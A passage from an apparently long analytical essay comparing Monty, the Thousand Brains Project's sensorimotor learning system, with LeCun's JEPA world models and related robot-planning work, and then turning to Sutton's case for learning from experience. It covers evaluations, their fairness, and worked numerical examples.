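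Then the sensor moves by v, and every hypothesis k shifts by the same amount, turned according to its own assumed rotation R_k:

x_k ← x_k + R_k⁻¹ v

The module looks up what it has stored near the new position and compares this with what the sensor now registers. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module* gives the size of the update:

e_k ← e_k + Δpose + Δfeatures, with −1 ≤ Δpose ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ Δfeatures ≤ 1

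If the model has no point within a set distance of the new position, Δpose is −1, because the hypothesis then implies that the sensor is in empty space. Otherwise Δpose ranges from 1 for a perfect match of surface orientation to −1 for the worst mismatch, and only the best nearby match counts. Colour and other features can add evidence but never subtract it, so a blue mug can still match the model of a red one. The project admits that this only partly works, because a hypothesis that gains evidence from colour pulls ahead of one that doesn't, so the wrong colour still counts against an object indirectly.

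Monty stops when the leading hypothesis, k*, is ahead of every rival by a margin θ:

e_k* − θ > e_j for every other hypothesis j

In the documentation, θ is a percentage of the leader's score. At 20%, for example, no rival may have more than 80% of the leader's evidence. Monty can stop in two other ways. After a maximum number of steps, for example 500, it gives the leading hypothesis as its answer. And if several rotations of one object stay level for five steps in a row, it reports that the object is symmetrical, meaning that no movement of the sensor could tell those rotations apart.

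When there are several patches, each has its own learning module, and the modules share hypotheses, which the project calls voting. Suppose one finger is on a mug's rim and another is on its handle. The first finger's hypotheses are about its own position, so the second can't use them directly. The first module therefore adds the offset between the fingers, turned to match each hypothesised orientation, to get where the second finger should be. The second module then raises the scores of its own hypotheses near those places. If both fingers feel something mug-like but in an impossible arrangement, their modules don't support each other's hypotheses. Each module rescales its scores to run from −1 to 1 before sending them, so a module that has taken more steps doesn't outweigh the rest.

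Monty also has to decide where to move next. The simplest policy is a random walk that turns back at the object's edge. A second policy imitates a finger by following the surface and any ridge it meets, such as a rim. The third, the hypothesis-testing policy, uses the stored models. It lays the two leading candidates over each other, in the positions and rotations it has inferred for them, and finds the point on the first that lies farthest from any point on the second:

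i* = argmax_i min_j ‖a_i − b_j‖

where a_i are the points of the leading candidate and b_j those of its rival. The motor system then moves the sensor to that point.

Leadholm and colleagues illustrate this with a mug and a soup can. As an invented example, suppose that the two are equally wide, the sensor starts on a plain curved wall, and the margin is 20%. The first reading gives both hypotheses 0.5 for features. Three movements along the wall fit both equally, each adding 0.9 for pose and 0.6 for features, so both reach 5.0. Monty can't stop yet, because the rival's score would have to be below 4.0. The policy compares the two models and finds that the walls coincide but the mug's handle sticks out several centimetres from anything on the can, so it moves the sensor to where the handle should be. If the sensor finds the handle, the mug gains another 1.5 and reaches 6.5. The can has nothing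 stored there, so it loses 1 and falls to 4.0, well below the new limit of 5.2. The same step removes every hypothesis in which the mug's handle points some other way, since those also have nothing stored there. If the leading hypothesis had the rotation wrong, the sensor would miss the handle and the search would continue.

### The 2025 evaluation

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator called Habitat on the YCB set, 77 common household objects that robotics researchers use. Each trial presented one object on its own. A random guess would be right 1.3% of the time.

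| Condition at recognition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned rotations, sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, sensor noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, sensor noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise shifted each sensed location by about 2 mm and each surface direction by about 2°, among other disturbances. Monty's training included neither noise nor changed colours. The last row is the most informative, because some of these objects would be hard for a person to tell apart by shape alone. Image networks, by contrast, tend to rely on texture. Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty's evidence scores for ten of the objects and found that cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups, with a yellow cup far from a yellow sugar box.

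The hypothesis-testing policy contributed least, though it looks like the cleverest part of the system. Adding it to the finger-like policy raised the share of objects Monty identified from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps to a confident answer from 30 to 28. The project team expects deliberate movement to matter more on harder tasks, which is plausible but untested. Voting reduced the number of steps considerably with about the same accuracy, but some of that gain may come from the stopping rule. Monty finished as soon as any two modules had reached an answer, and the fastest two of eight will usually finish sooner than a group of only two, even if they share no information.

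For comparison, the team trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, on colour and depth images of the whole object. Monty had to stay at one viewpoint without its hypothesis-testing policy, so that neither system could see the back of the object. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly at new rotations, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. That transformer went through its images 75 times. When it saw each only once, as Monty did, it was barely better than chance. After eight views Monty reached 88%, though its mean error in rotation was still 46°. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs matched Monty at naming objects but not at judging their rotation.

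In another experiment, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without revisiting earlier ones. Monty's accuracy on everything learned so far fell only slightly. The pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

The largest numbers are for the computation used in learning. The pretrained transformer needed about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as Monty, counting its pretraining. For the transformer trained from scratch, the paper prints the multiple as "34,0000", but the image counts show that it should be about 34,000. Pretraining went through 14 million images 90 times, or 1.26 billion images in all, while training from scratch went through 14 views of 77 objects 75 times, or 80,850 images. Each image takes the same number of operations in both cases, so pretraining took about 15,600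 times as many, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is about 34,000.

### How fair is the comparison?

The Thousand Brains Project's announcement of the results, *Major Milestone Alert*, stated that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient. In the paper, Leadholm and colleagues write that their main aim is not to show that Monty is better than every other learning system. They are right to be cautious, because several features of the comparison favour Monty.

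The most important difference is geometry. Monty receives the exact position of every point it touches and the direction the surface faces there, in one coordinate system, and its software contains the rules for turning and shifting objects in three dimensions. A viewer of the Thousand Brains Project's *A Comprehensive Overview of Monty* (2023) objected that measuring depth "adds a superpower" that the corresponding patch of the visual cortex doesn't have. The transformer also received depth, but only as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and it had to learn what rotation is from about a thousand images. So the low error on rotation shows that built-in geometry is very useful for a geometric task. Monty's designers would say that this is why they built it in, and for physical objects they have a good case. But the result doesn't show that their learning rule would do well on a problem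 whose structure nobody had built in.

The figure of 528 million counts all the computation used in pretraining against a single small task. One pretrained network serves thousands of tasks, and this one had learned more than 21,000 categories before it was trained on YCB objects. It is fairer to count only the fine-tuning, which took 25 passes through the images instead of 75. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning used roughly 11,000 times as much computation as Monty. That ratio is still huge, but fine-tuning on a thousand images takes minutes on one graphics chip, so the saving matters mainly for a device that has to learn constantly on little power.

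Monty resists forgetting partly because it gives each new object a fresh reference frame, which leaves little for a new object to overwrite. Its memory grows as it learns, but Leadholm and colleagues reply that it holds only about 4 million numbers after all 77 objects, against 86 million in the transformer, and that an earlier model with a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. The more important gap is that the team didn't report testing a frozen pretrained transformer that stores its summary of each training image and identifies a new image by finding the nearest summary. That system wouldn't overwrite anything either. The experiment therefore shows only that Monty forgets less than a network that keeps changing all its weights, a kind of network already known to forget badly.

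Monty stores each object separately and checks its hypotheses against all of them during recognition, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of objects. With 77 objects, it compares well with the transformers on accuracy for a given amount of computation. With 21,000, it would need about 270 times as much computation, while a transformer's would hardly change. When a forum member raised this problem, the team guessed that one module should hold perhaps 10 to 100 objects. They expect later versions to merge similar models and build large objects from shared parts. Until Monty can do this, its efficiency advantage applies only to small collections.

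It also matters which systems Monty is compared with. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* describes how Monty is related to particle filters, which robots use to work out where they are by keeping many guesses and discarding those that fit badly, and to methods that let a robot map a room while moving through it. Monty applies the same strategy to the surface of an object such as a mug. Engineers have also built specialised systems that find an object's position and rotation from colour and depth images. Because these systems do the same task as Monty, comparing Monty with them would be more informative than comparing it with a general image classifier.

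### What is still missing

The task was narrow, as Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge. Monty recognised rigid, motionless objects, one at a time, in a simulation. It didn't handle objects that move or change, objects made of other objects, or actions that alter the world. The project designed Monty to learn without labels but used labels in every experiment. Much of what makes embodiment attractive, such as pushing something to see what happens, is therefore undemonstrated in this system.

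Some problems lie in the algorithm itself. The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Bounded Evidence Performance* explains that evidence scores grow without limit, so when Monty moves from one object to another, the correct new hypothesis has to overtake a wrong one that has been accumulating evidence for longer. Capping the scores solves this but makes older evidence fade, so a handle Monty touched many steps ago no longer influences what it recognises. The project lists this as an open problem. One user also reported, in *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, that Monty recognised upright handwritten characters but not rotated ones. That may only be a matter of settings, but Monty's good results on rotation come from solid objects with measured depth.

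Work in 2026 addresses some of these gaps. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), in the first quarter the team improved its modelling of compositional objects, such as a mug with a logo on it, and built a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Monty needs the physics simulator because it can't learn what happens when it pushes something unless the simulator calculates the result. The team also finished a set of tools for ultrasound. The project's *Ultrasound Perception with Monty* describes the data, which come from scanning real objects, including a mug, a tin of spam and a rubber heart, with a position-tracked probe. Ultrasound suits Monty because a probe shows only a thin slice at a time and the operator has to move it. It would also be the first serious test on real sensors, and the project's *Improve Monty's Performance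 on Ultrasound* calls strong performance from limited data "a major open challenge".

Soft objects are harder because dead reckoning assumes that two points on an object stay the same distance apart, which is false of a T-shirt or a cable. The Thousand Brains Project's *London Retreat Demos* (2026) describes a retreat where researchers discussed representing such objects with models of fewer dimensions, since a cable is in effect a line however it bends. They also looked for an alternative to voting on locations. These were early ideas, and they concern parts of the core mechanism.

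Scaling up Monty would also raise a hardware problem. *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026) points out that each learning module applies its own stored models to its own input. Graphics chips get much of their speed from applying one set of weights to many inputs at once, so hardware that suits deep learning may be a poor fit for Monty. An approach can fall behind for this reason even if nobody has examined its ideas and rejected them.

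### From mugs to mathematics

Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins claim in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) that one algorithm serves everything from touch to language. The case for Monty as a route to AGI depends on this claim, because a better way to recognise mugs would help robot builders but wouldn't lead there. On their theory, the brain represents democracy or algebra as it represents a mug, by storing features at locations in a reference frame, and thinking amounts to moving through that frame.

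The argument has three steps. First, the cortex has a similar layered structure everywhere, which suggests that it does a similar job everywhere. Second, animals have grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal crosses a room, somewhat like a coordinate system. Third, evolution could have copied this navigation machinery into every cortical column and used it for objects and then for ideas. None of these steps is absurd, but each is an inference, and parts of the cortex with similar structure could perform different computations.

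The best direct evidence the project cites is a 2016 experiment by Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues. Volunteers learned about cartoon birds whose necks and legs varied in length, so each bird had a position in a two-dimensional "space" of shapes. When the volunteers imagined one bird changing into another, brain scans showed the kind of six-sided pattern that grid cells produce during movement through a real place. So people can use something like a map for an abstract subject. The experiment doesn't show that each cortical column has its own map, because a scan averages over a huge number of cells. The project argues that finding maps in and around the hippocampus doesn't rule them out in columns, and that they would be harder to measure there because columns learn more slowly. Its FAQ asks experimental neuroscientists to help find a way to measure them.

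The software also falls short of the theory. Monty's method requires the distance and direction the sensor has moved. The hardware supplies these for a camera or a finger, but nobody can yet say what the equivalent would be between two steps of a proof, or between the words "court" and "justice". In the bird experiment, the researchers chose the two dimensions beforehand. A thinking machine would have to discover the right dimensions itself, and many subjects, such as family trees or legal rules, may not fit a space with distances and angles. Monty doesn't yet address this problem. No published result shows it learning any language, and at the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026: Q&A with the Team* (2025), viewers were still asking how soon it might.

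Language models are also a problem for the theory, since they became fluent, and then good enough at mathematics to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, without a body. Defenders of embodiment can answer that the models learned from text by people who had bodies, and so were grounded indirectly. If so, a new system could acquire abstract knowledge the same way, without repeating a childhood. The strongest case for embodiment is then physical skill, where there are few written records to learn from.

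On the project's forum, in *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, Hawkins argues that we should judge whether a system is intelligent by how it works inside, not by how well it performs, just as we call both a laptop and the chip in a toaster computers because of their design. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the opposite approach and measure only what a system can do. Hawkins's position is coherent, but it doesn't help a funder choose between routes, because a machine could have the right internal design and still be unable to do much. A more useful test would compare Monty with the best specialised robot vision on thousands of real objects in cluttered scenes. That experiment would cost far less than training a large model, and it would show whether Monty still leads outside a set of 77 objects.

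## What would a learned model of the physical world add?

A robot that can predict the results of its actions can try out several in its model and carry out only the best. Monty does this to a limited extent when it looks for a mug's handle, but only with geometry that its designers built in. Yann LeCun wants a neural network to learn such predictions mostly by watching video, which is plentiful, so that the network needs only a little practice with a robot.

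### Why LeCun rejects predicting every pixel

An LLM can predict the next word by giving a probability to each entry in a finite vocabulary. A video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a small frame of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, could be any of roughly 10^473,000 images.

Developers can instead train a network to output one frame and penalise it for the squared difference from the real one. Suppose a ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. The frame with the lowest expected penalty shows a faint ball on each side, which never happens. Newer video generators avoid this by drawing one possible future at random, so the ball appears sharply on one side, but they still have to fill in the rest of the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each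 blade of grass in a field, which nobody can predict and a robot seldom needs to know. LeCun objects that a network wastes capacity on such details. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he said that a generative model built to predict "every detail of the future" will fail.

LeCun also objects to predicting words for a different reason. He argues that LLMs know only the "discrete world of text" and can't predict the consequences of their actions. GPT-6 Astra's simulations of the ARC mazes are evidence against that as a general claim, but not against a narrower claim about physical objects. Tech Brew (2025) reports his forecast that world models will be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years (late 2028 at the earliest), and that nobody "in their right mind" will then use today's kind of LLM.

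### How the system learns

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that stands for an image or a clip. Let x be the part of a video that the system sees and y a part that it doesn't. An encoder E turns x into a representation, and a second encoder Ē does the same for y. A predictor P then receives E(x), together with a marker Δ showing which part is missing, and guesses the representation of y. The loss is the gap between the guess and the target:

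L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and "sg" is a safeguard explained below. The system never turns the prediction back into pixels, so if the encoders leave out the grass, the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

The freedom to leave things out also makes JEPA fragile. In an invented example, both encoders turn a picture of a rolling ball into a single number, c times the ball's position, and the predictor always predicts that the ball will move one unit. The ball goes from 2 to 3.1 in one clip and from 7 to 7.8 in another.

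| c | Error on first clip | Error on second clip | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent can lower the loss just by shrinking c, and the loss reaches zero when the encoders output 0 for every picture, which researchers call collapse. A collapsed system makes perfect predictions but is useless, because it gives a ball on the table and a ball on the floor the same representation.

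V-JEPA 2, Meta's largest model of this type, uses two safeguards against collapse. First, training treats the target as a fixed number (the "sg", for stop-gradient), so it never adjusts Ē to make the target easier to hit. Second, the weights of Ē follow those of E as a slow running average. In the example, if E cut its c to 0.1 while Ē still used 1, the average loss would rise from 0.15 to 4.9. Collapse is therefore hard to reach but still possible, since the loss would be zero if both encoders drifted to a constant together. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that theorists only partly understand why the method works.

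A newer approach, which Balestriero and LeCun (2025) introduced in *LeJEPA*, adds a penalty that makes collapse expensive. It projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. If every one-dimensional projection does, a theorem guarantees that the whole cloud of representations does too. A constant output has no spread at all, so it fails the test. The total loss in LeWorldModel is

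L = L_pred + λ·SIGReg(Z)

where L_pred is the prediction error, Z the batch of representations, SIGReg the average result of the tests over 1,024 directions, and λ the weight of the penalty, 0.1 by default. In the example with the ball, a crude stand-in for the penalty is (1 − c)², with a weight of 1. Then c = 0 costs 1, c = 1 costs 0.15, and the cheapest value is about 0.93, so the encoder keeps the ball's position.

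LeWorldModel did worse than older methods in a very simple simulated world where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that so few things vary there that the encoder struggles to spread its outputs over a 192-dimensional bell curve, as the penalty requires. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes another penalty, so researchers haven't settled how best to prevent collapse.

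### Planning with predictions

To turn a JEPA into a planner, developers train its predictor on actions as well, so that it answers "what will the representation be if the arm moves this way?" A person then supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation z and the goal picture into z_g, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

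where s is the position of the robot's hand. In V-JEPA 2 the planner draws 800 candidate actions at random, predicts the result of each, and scores it by its distance from the goal. It keeps the best few, draws new candidates near them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the winning action, takes a new picture and plans again, so a bad prediction costs one step and not the whole task.

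This needs no reward signal and no training for the particular task. A user changes the task by changing the picture.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned to fill in hidden patches in more than a million hours of internet video, about sixty times the waking hours LeCun counts for a four-year-old. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, including failed attempts.

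Assran and colleagues tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with one ordinary camera and ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy. A policy maps the robot's observations directly to a movement, usually by imitating human demonstrations, and does not predict the consequences. Octo had been trained on over a million recorded robot runs before they tuned it on data from the same type of arm, while V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on 23,000 runs. The figures below are averages over the two laboratories.

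| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure rests on 20 attempts, so the small gap for moving a box is not meaningful, but most of the others are too large to be luck. The result is good evidence that watching video can replace much of a robot's practice, but weaker evidence of planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, a person had already divided the work into steps by giving the robot three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way "left"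 is for the arm.

They also ran the same planning method with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. In one laboratory, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and the box 50%. The two tied at 20% on grasping a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates at a time, and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800. Cosmos may have done worse partly because it could consider fewer candidates, but a robot also needs to choose quickly. The test supports LeCun's view that generating video is an inefficient way to choose an action, but it provides less evidence about whether a faster generator would choose badly.

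Even 16 seconds is slow for a kitchen. LeWorldModel, with 15 million parameters, plans in under a second and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, but DINO-WM also predicts representations, so the speedup isn't evidence against generating pixels. LeWorldModel was more reliable than DINO-WM at pushing a block to a target, but slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm. Maes and colleagues also measured the model's surprise, the gap between its prediction and what followed. Surprise jumped when an object teleported and rose much less when an object changed colour. All these tests were in simulation, and they used short sequences of actions because prediction errors build up as the model predicts further ahead.

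### What would have happened otherwise?

To plan, a robot needs to predict what will happen if it takes an action. Learning from a mistake requires the harder judgment of what would have happened in the same circumstances if it had done something else. For example, if a boat steers left and misses its mooring, the right correction depends on whether the heading was a bad choice or the current was unlucky.

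In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun prove that ordinary experience alone, however much of it there is, can't show what a different action would have produced on the same occasion. A small example shows the core of the argument. Let U be a hidden influence, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In one world, actions a and b both produce the outcome U. In another, a produces U and b produces 1 − U. Anyone who tries a and b on many separate occasions will see the same evenly spread outcomes in both worlds. But if a produces 0.9 on some occasion, b would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. The data can't show which is right because no one can go back and try b on that same occasion.

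Neither a larger network nor a generator that gives every outcome the correct probability removes this limit. Such a generator turns hidden random numbers into outcomes, and it can pair the numbers with outcomes differently for each action without changing any testable prediction. The limit therefore applies equally to LLMs, video generators and JEPAs, unless the system has a simulator that can rerun the same occasion or prior knowledge of how the hidden influence works.

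Balestriero and colleagues get round the limit with an assumption from physics, that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. They then estimate the alternative outcome with one addition and one subtraction:

ẑ(b) = z(a) + μ(b) − μ(a)

Here z(a) is what actually happened after action a, and μ is what the world model predicts for each action. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* retells Balestriero's example of a boat that steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To find where the boat would have ended up after steering right, the method adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right.

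This is reasonable over short periods. In a short time h, the engine and the current each move the boat by an amount proportional to h. The engine also carries the boat into water where the current differs, so each slightly changes the other's effect, but this interaction is proportional to h². When h is small enough, the share of the disturbance's variation that the method misses falls to about a quarter of its previous value each time h is halved. Balestriero and colleagues prove that no other method using the same information can achieve a faster rate in all cases.

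Balestriero and colleagues tested the rule in simulators with hidden disturbances, such as an offset in a robot's joint, and measured how much of the variation in the true alternative outcome each method explained. In four of the simulators (a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the world model alone explained 38–46%. Adding the observed outcome raised this to 86–96% without further training. A comparison method that knew the exact physics but not the disturbance explained 49–51%. In a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%. They also tested whether the methods could find an action that would have reached a goal on the occasion just observed. The counterfactual model found one 35–69% of the time, against 14–23% for the method that knew the exact physics.

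The gain is large partly because Balestriero and colleagues set the disturbances to account for about half of the variation and gave only their method access to the outcome that revealed the disturbance. As they acknowledge, engineers have long used the idea behind the rule to correct for disturbances in machinery. Their contribution is to show that it works with models that learn from images, and to state when it fails.

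If a disturbance multiplies the command, as when a robot's worn motor delivers only part of its power, the assumption fails, and the method explained 6–11%, against 41–42% for the unaided model. The assumption also fails when contact begins or ends during the step. For a block that a pusher might or might not touch, the rule did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with perfect physics. Picking things up, folding and assembling all involve contact, so the method currently suits steering a vehicle better than clearing a table.

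The results also give mixed support to LeCun's case against predicting pixels. The rule fails on raw images, because subtracting one picture from another leaves a ghost image of the boat instead of moving it, which supports predicting in a compact representation. But one of the encoders had learned by reconstructing missing patches of pixels, and it did about as well as the others. So a network may learn a useful representation by predicting pixels, then plan with that representation instead of pixels.

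Developers of other world models sometimes claim more ability to answer what-if questions than they have shown. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) cites Vista, a model of road scenes whose creators say it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". Such models receive the moments before an event and a different steering path, then generate a plausible continuation. They don't use what actually happened next, which could show, for example, how slippery the road was. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls such output "conditional generation with causal language attached".

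### Two rivals

Other companies build models that do generate what a viewer would see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates interactive scenes. According to VentureBeat, Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, turns a description or an image into a three-dimensional scene made of millions of tiny coloured particles. The user can move through the scene, but that is easier to model than what happens when the user knocks something over.

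One argument for rendering is that it gives robots somewhere to practise. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* argues that generated worlds could supply cheap and abundant data where collecting enough real-world data is very expensive or impossible. A robot that will rely on a camera needs images to practise on, and JEPA doesn't produce any. Rendering also lets people check a prediction by looking at it. PAN 2, an open model that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, is meant to combine the approaches. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the scene, so that people can compare its predictions with reality.

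The most detailed recent scores come from the startup Odyssey. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey-3, which the company opened to the public in autumn 2026, scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of whether generated video obeys the physics of liquids, solids, light, magnetism and heat. That score came from a single run in which a selection method chose the best of eight videos for each problem. Without selection, the model averaged 63.37 over four runs, which is the fairer figure. By Odyssey's own evaluation, the model also came first in three of four categories of WorldMark, another test of generated worlds.

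Neither test measures how well a robot performs tasks. Odyssey says that a controller attached to the model ran several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the arms recovered from failed grasps although no demonstration included a failed grasp. If independent laboratories confirm this, it would be the strongest challenge to LeCun's claim, because a generative model would need as little robot data as JEPA does. Outsiders can't yet test the controller because Odyssey's public preview doesn't include it.

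The other rival is the robot policy built on a large pretrained network. Octo is a fairly small example. Larger ones, the vision-language-action models, build on networks pretrained on images and text. Unlike planners, these policies act without searching through hundreds of candidates, and they take instructions in words, while V-JEPA 2 needs a picture of the goal. But they choose movements without predicting the results, which may be why they did badly on the Tower of Hanoi in the Tufts study.

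The distinction between the two rivals is becoming less clear. In September 2026 the video company Runway released Praxis-1, which starts from a network pretrained on video instead of text and learns to control robots. Runway's co-chief executive Germanidis reasons in *Runway*, an essay the company sponsored, that data from robots is limited but video is practically infinite. LeCun starts from the same premise and disagrees only about what the network should predict. A fair test would give a JEPA planner, a video-based policy and a language-based policy the same hours of data from one robot and the same unfamiliar tasks. V-JEPA 2's comparison included only one policy, Octo, which dates from 2024.

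Policies are ahead commercially. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* reports that Skild, which sells one control system for many kinds of robot, claimed revenue of about $30 million within months of starting to sell it, from customers in security, warehouses and factories. This revenue shows that the robots are useful in places that suit them, which is far short of general skill.

### Well funded, but hard to see into

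Deep learning research on the physical world is well funded. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, and AMD plans to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. But not all of this money goes towards robots, as the term "world model" also covers video games, film effects and weather forecasting. Fortune (2026) describes Overworld, a small startup building game worlds that change as a player walks through them, and notes that the near-term uses of world models are less obvious than those of AI coding tools. The total funding of companies that use the label would therefore overstate investment in physical skill.

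Outsiders also struggle to find out what the money has achieved. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report from September on a panel at the All In conference. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and is now AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase". According to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, he later said by email that it had no plans to announce products or timelines. Even Physicl, which supplies training data, didn't know what its customers were building. One explanation is that a company with plenty of money gains little by showing rivals which application works.

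AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and no product in June. It has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but as far as news coverage up to early December 2026 shows, it has announced no results of its own. LeCun's published evidence comes from his time at Meta and from university collaborations such as LeWorldModel. The company is less than a year old, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. But despite more than a billion dollars in funding, its work has not yet given outsiders a reason to raise or lower their estimate of JEPA's chances.

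This funding largely answers LeCun's complaint about a monoculture, since investors have backed his alternative on a scale that few research programmes ever see. It is a weaker answer to Jed McCaleb's complaint about transformers, because V-JEPA 2 is a transformer and improved in the usual ways. Training on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, a larger network raised it by 1.5 points, and longer training raised it by 0.8. World models predict different things from different data, but they learn in the same way as other deep learning systems.

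Jeff Hawkins's objection is further from being met, because a V-JEPA 2 robot stops learning when its training ends. The counterfactual method helps a robot cope with a persistent fault. Over three consecutive steps with a constant disturbance, it raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. But it reuses the latest error without changing the weights, so a robot that compensated for a misaligned joint would learn nothing lasting about its own arm.

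## Could general intelligence come from an agent's own experience?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks a machine lacks a central part of intelligence if its weights stop changing once people start to use it. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, which developers now use to refine LLMs. In Sutton's version, an agent acts, observes the results and adjusts for as long as it runs.

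Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it far beyond human ability, because new theorems and technologies aren't in human data yet. They also expect high-quality human text to run out. They want to replace it with data that the agent generates by acting and that improves as the agent does.

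When developers train an LLM on human ratings, an expert usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the expert's judgment limits what the system can learn. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who only reads cake recipes can't reward one that looks wrong but turns out well. They would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted. They also want an agent to have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant, for example, would follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice according to what had worked.

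An agent's own experience can include interacting with people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and its owner is part of that experience.

### Learning from a better guess

The consequences of an action often arrive late. A chess player may lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 20, and the result alone doesn't show which move was to blame. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, deals with this by using each prediction to correct the one before it.

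The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from situation s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ, a little below 1. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error δ measures how much better things have turned out than the agent predicted a moment earlier, and α sets how much a single error changes the estimate.

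In an invented example, an agent walks through rooms A, B and C to an exit. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing before that. All its estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After second walk | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After third walk | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many walks | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

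On the first walk, the agent learns nothing until it leaves C, when δ = 1 and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second, moving from B to C gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225. On the third, V(A) rises too. The agent can learn before a walk ends, and nobody has to tell it which move was right.

An agent that can choose its moves can use the same error to improve its behaviour. If δ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move it just tried, and if δ is negative, less likely. But all its estimates stay at zero until it finds the exit by chance, which could take a very long time in a large building.

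### Why board games were an easy case

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver helped to create, is the best evidence that a machine can learn without human examples. It started in 2017 with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and a network with random weights. For any position, the network estimated how promising each legal move was and who would win. AlphaZero used these estimates to search ahead, and mostly played the moves that the search had examined most. After each game against itself, training moved the network's move estimates closer to the search's choices and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better training targets. AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

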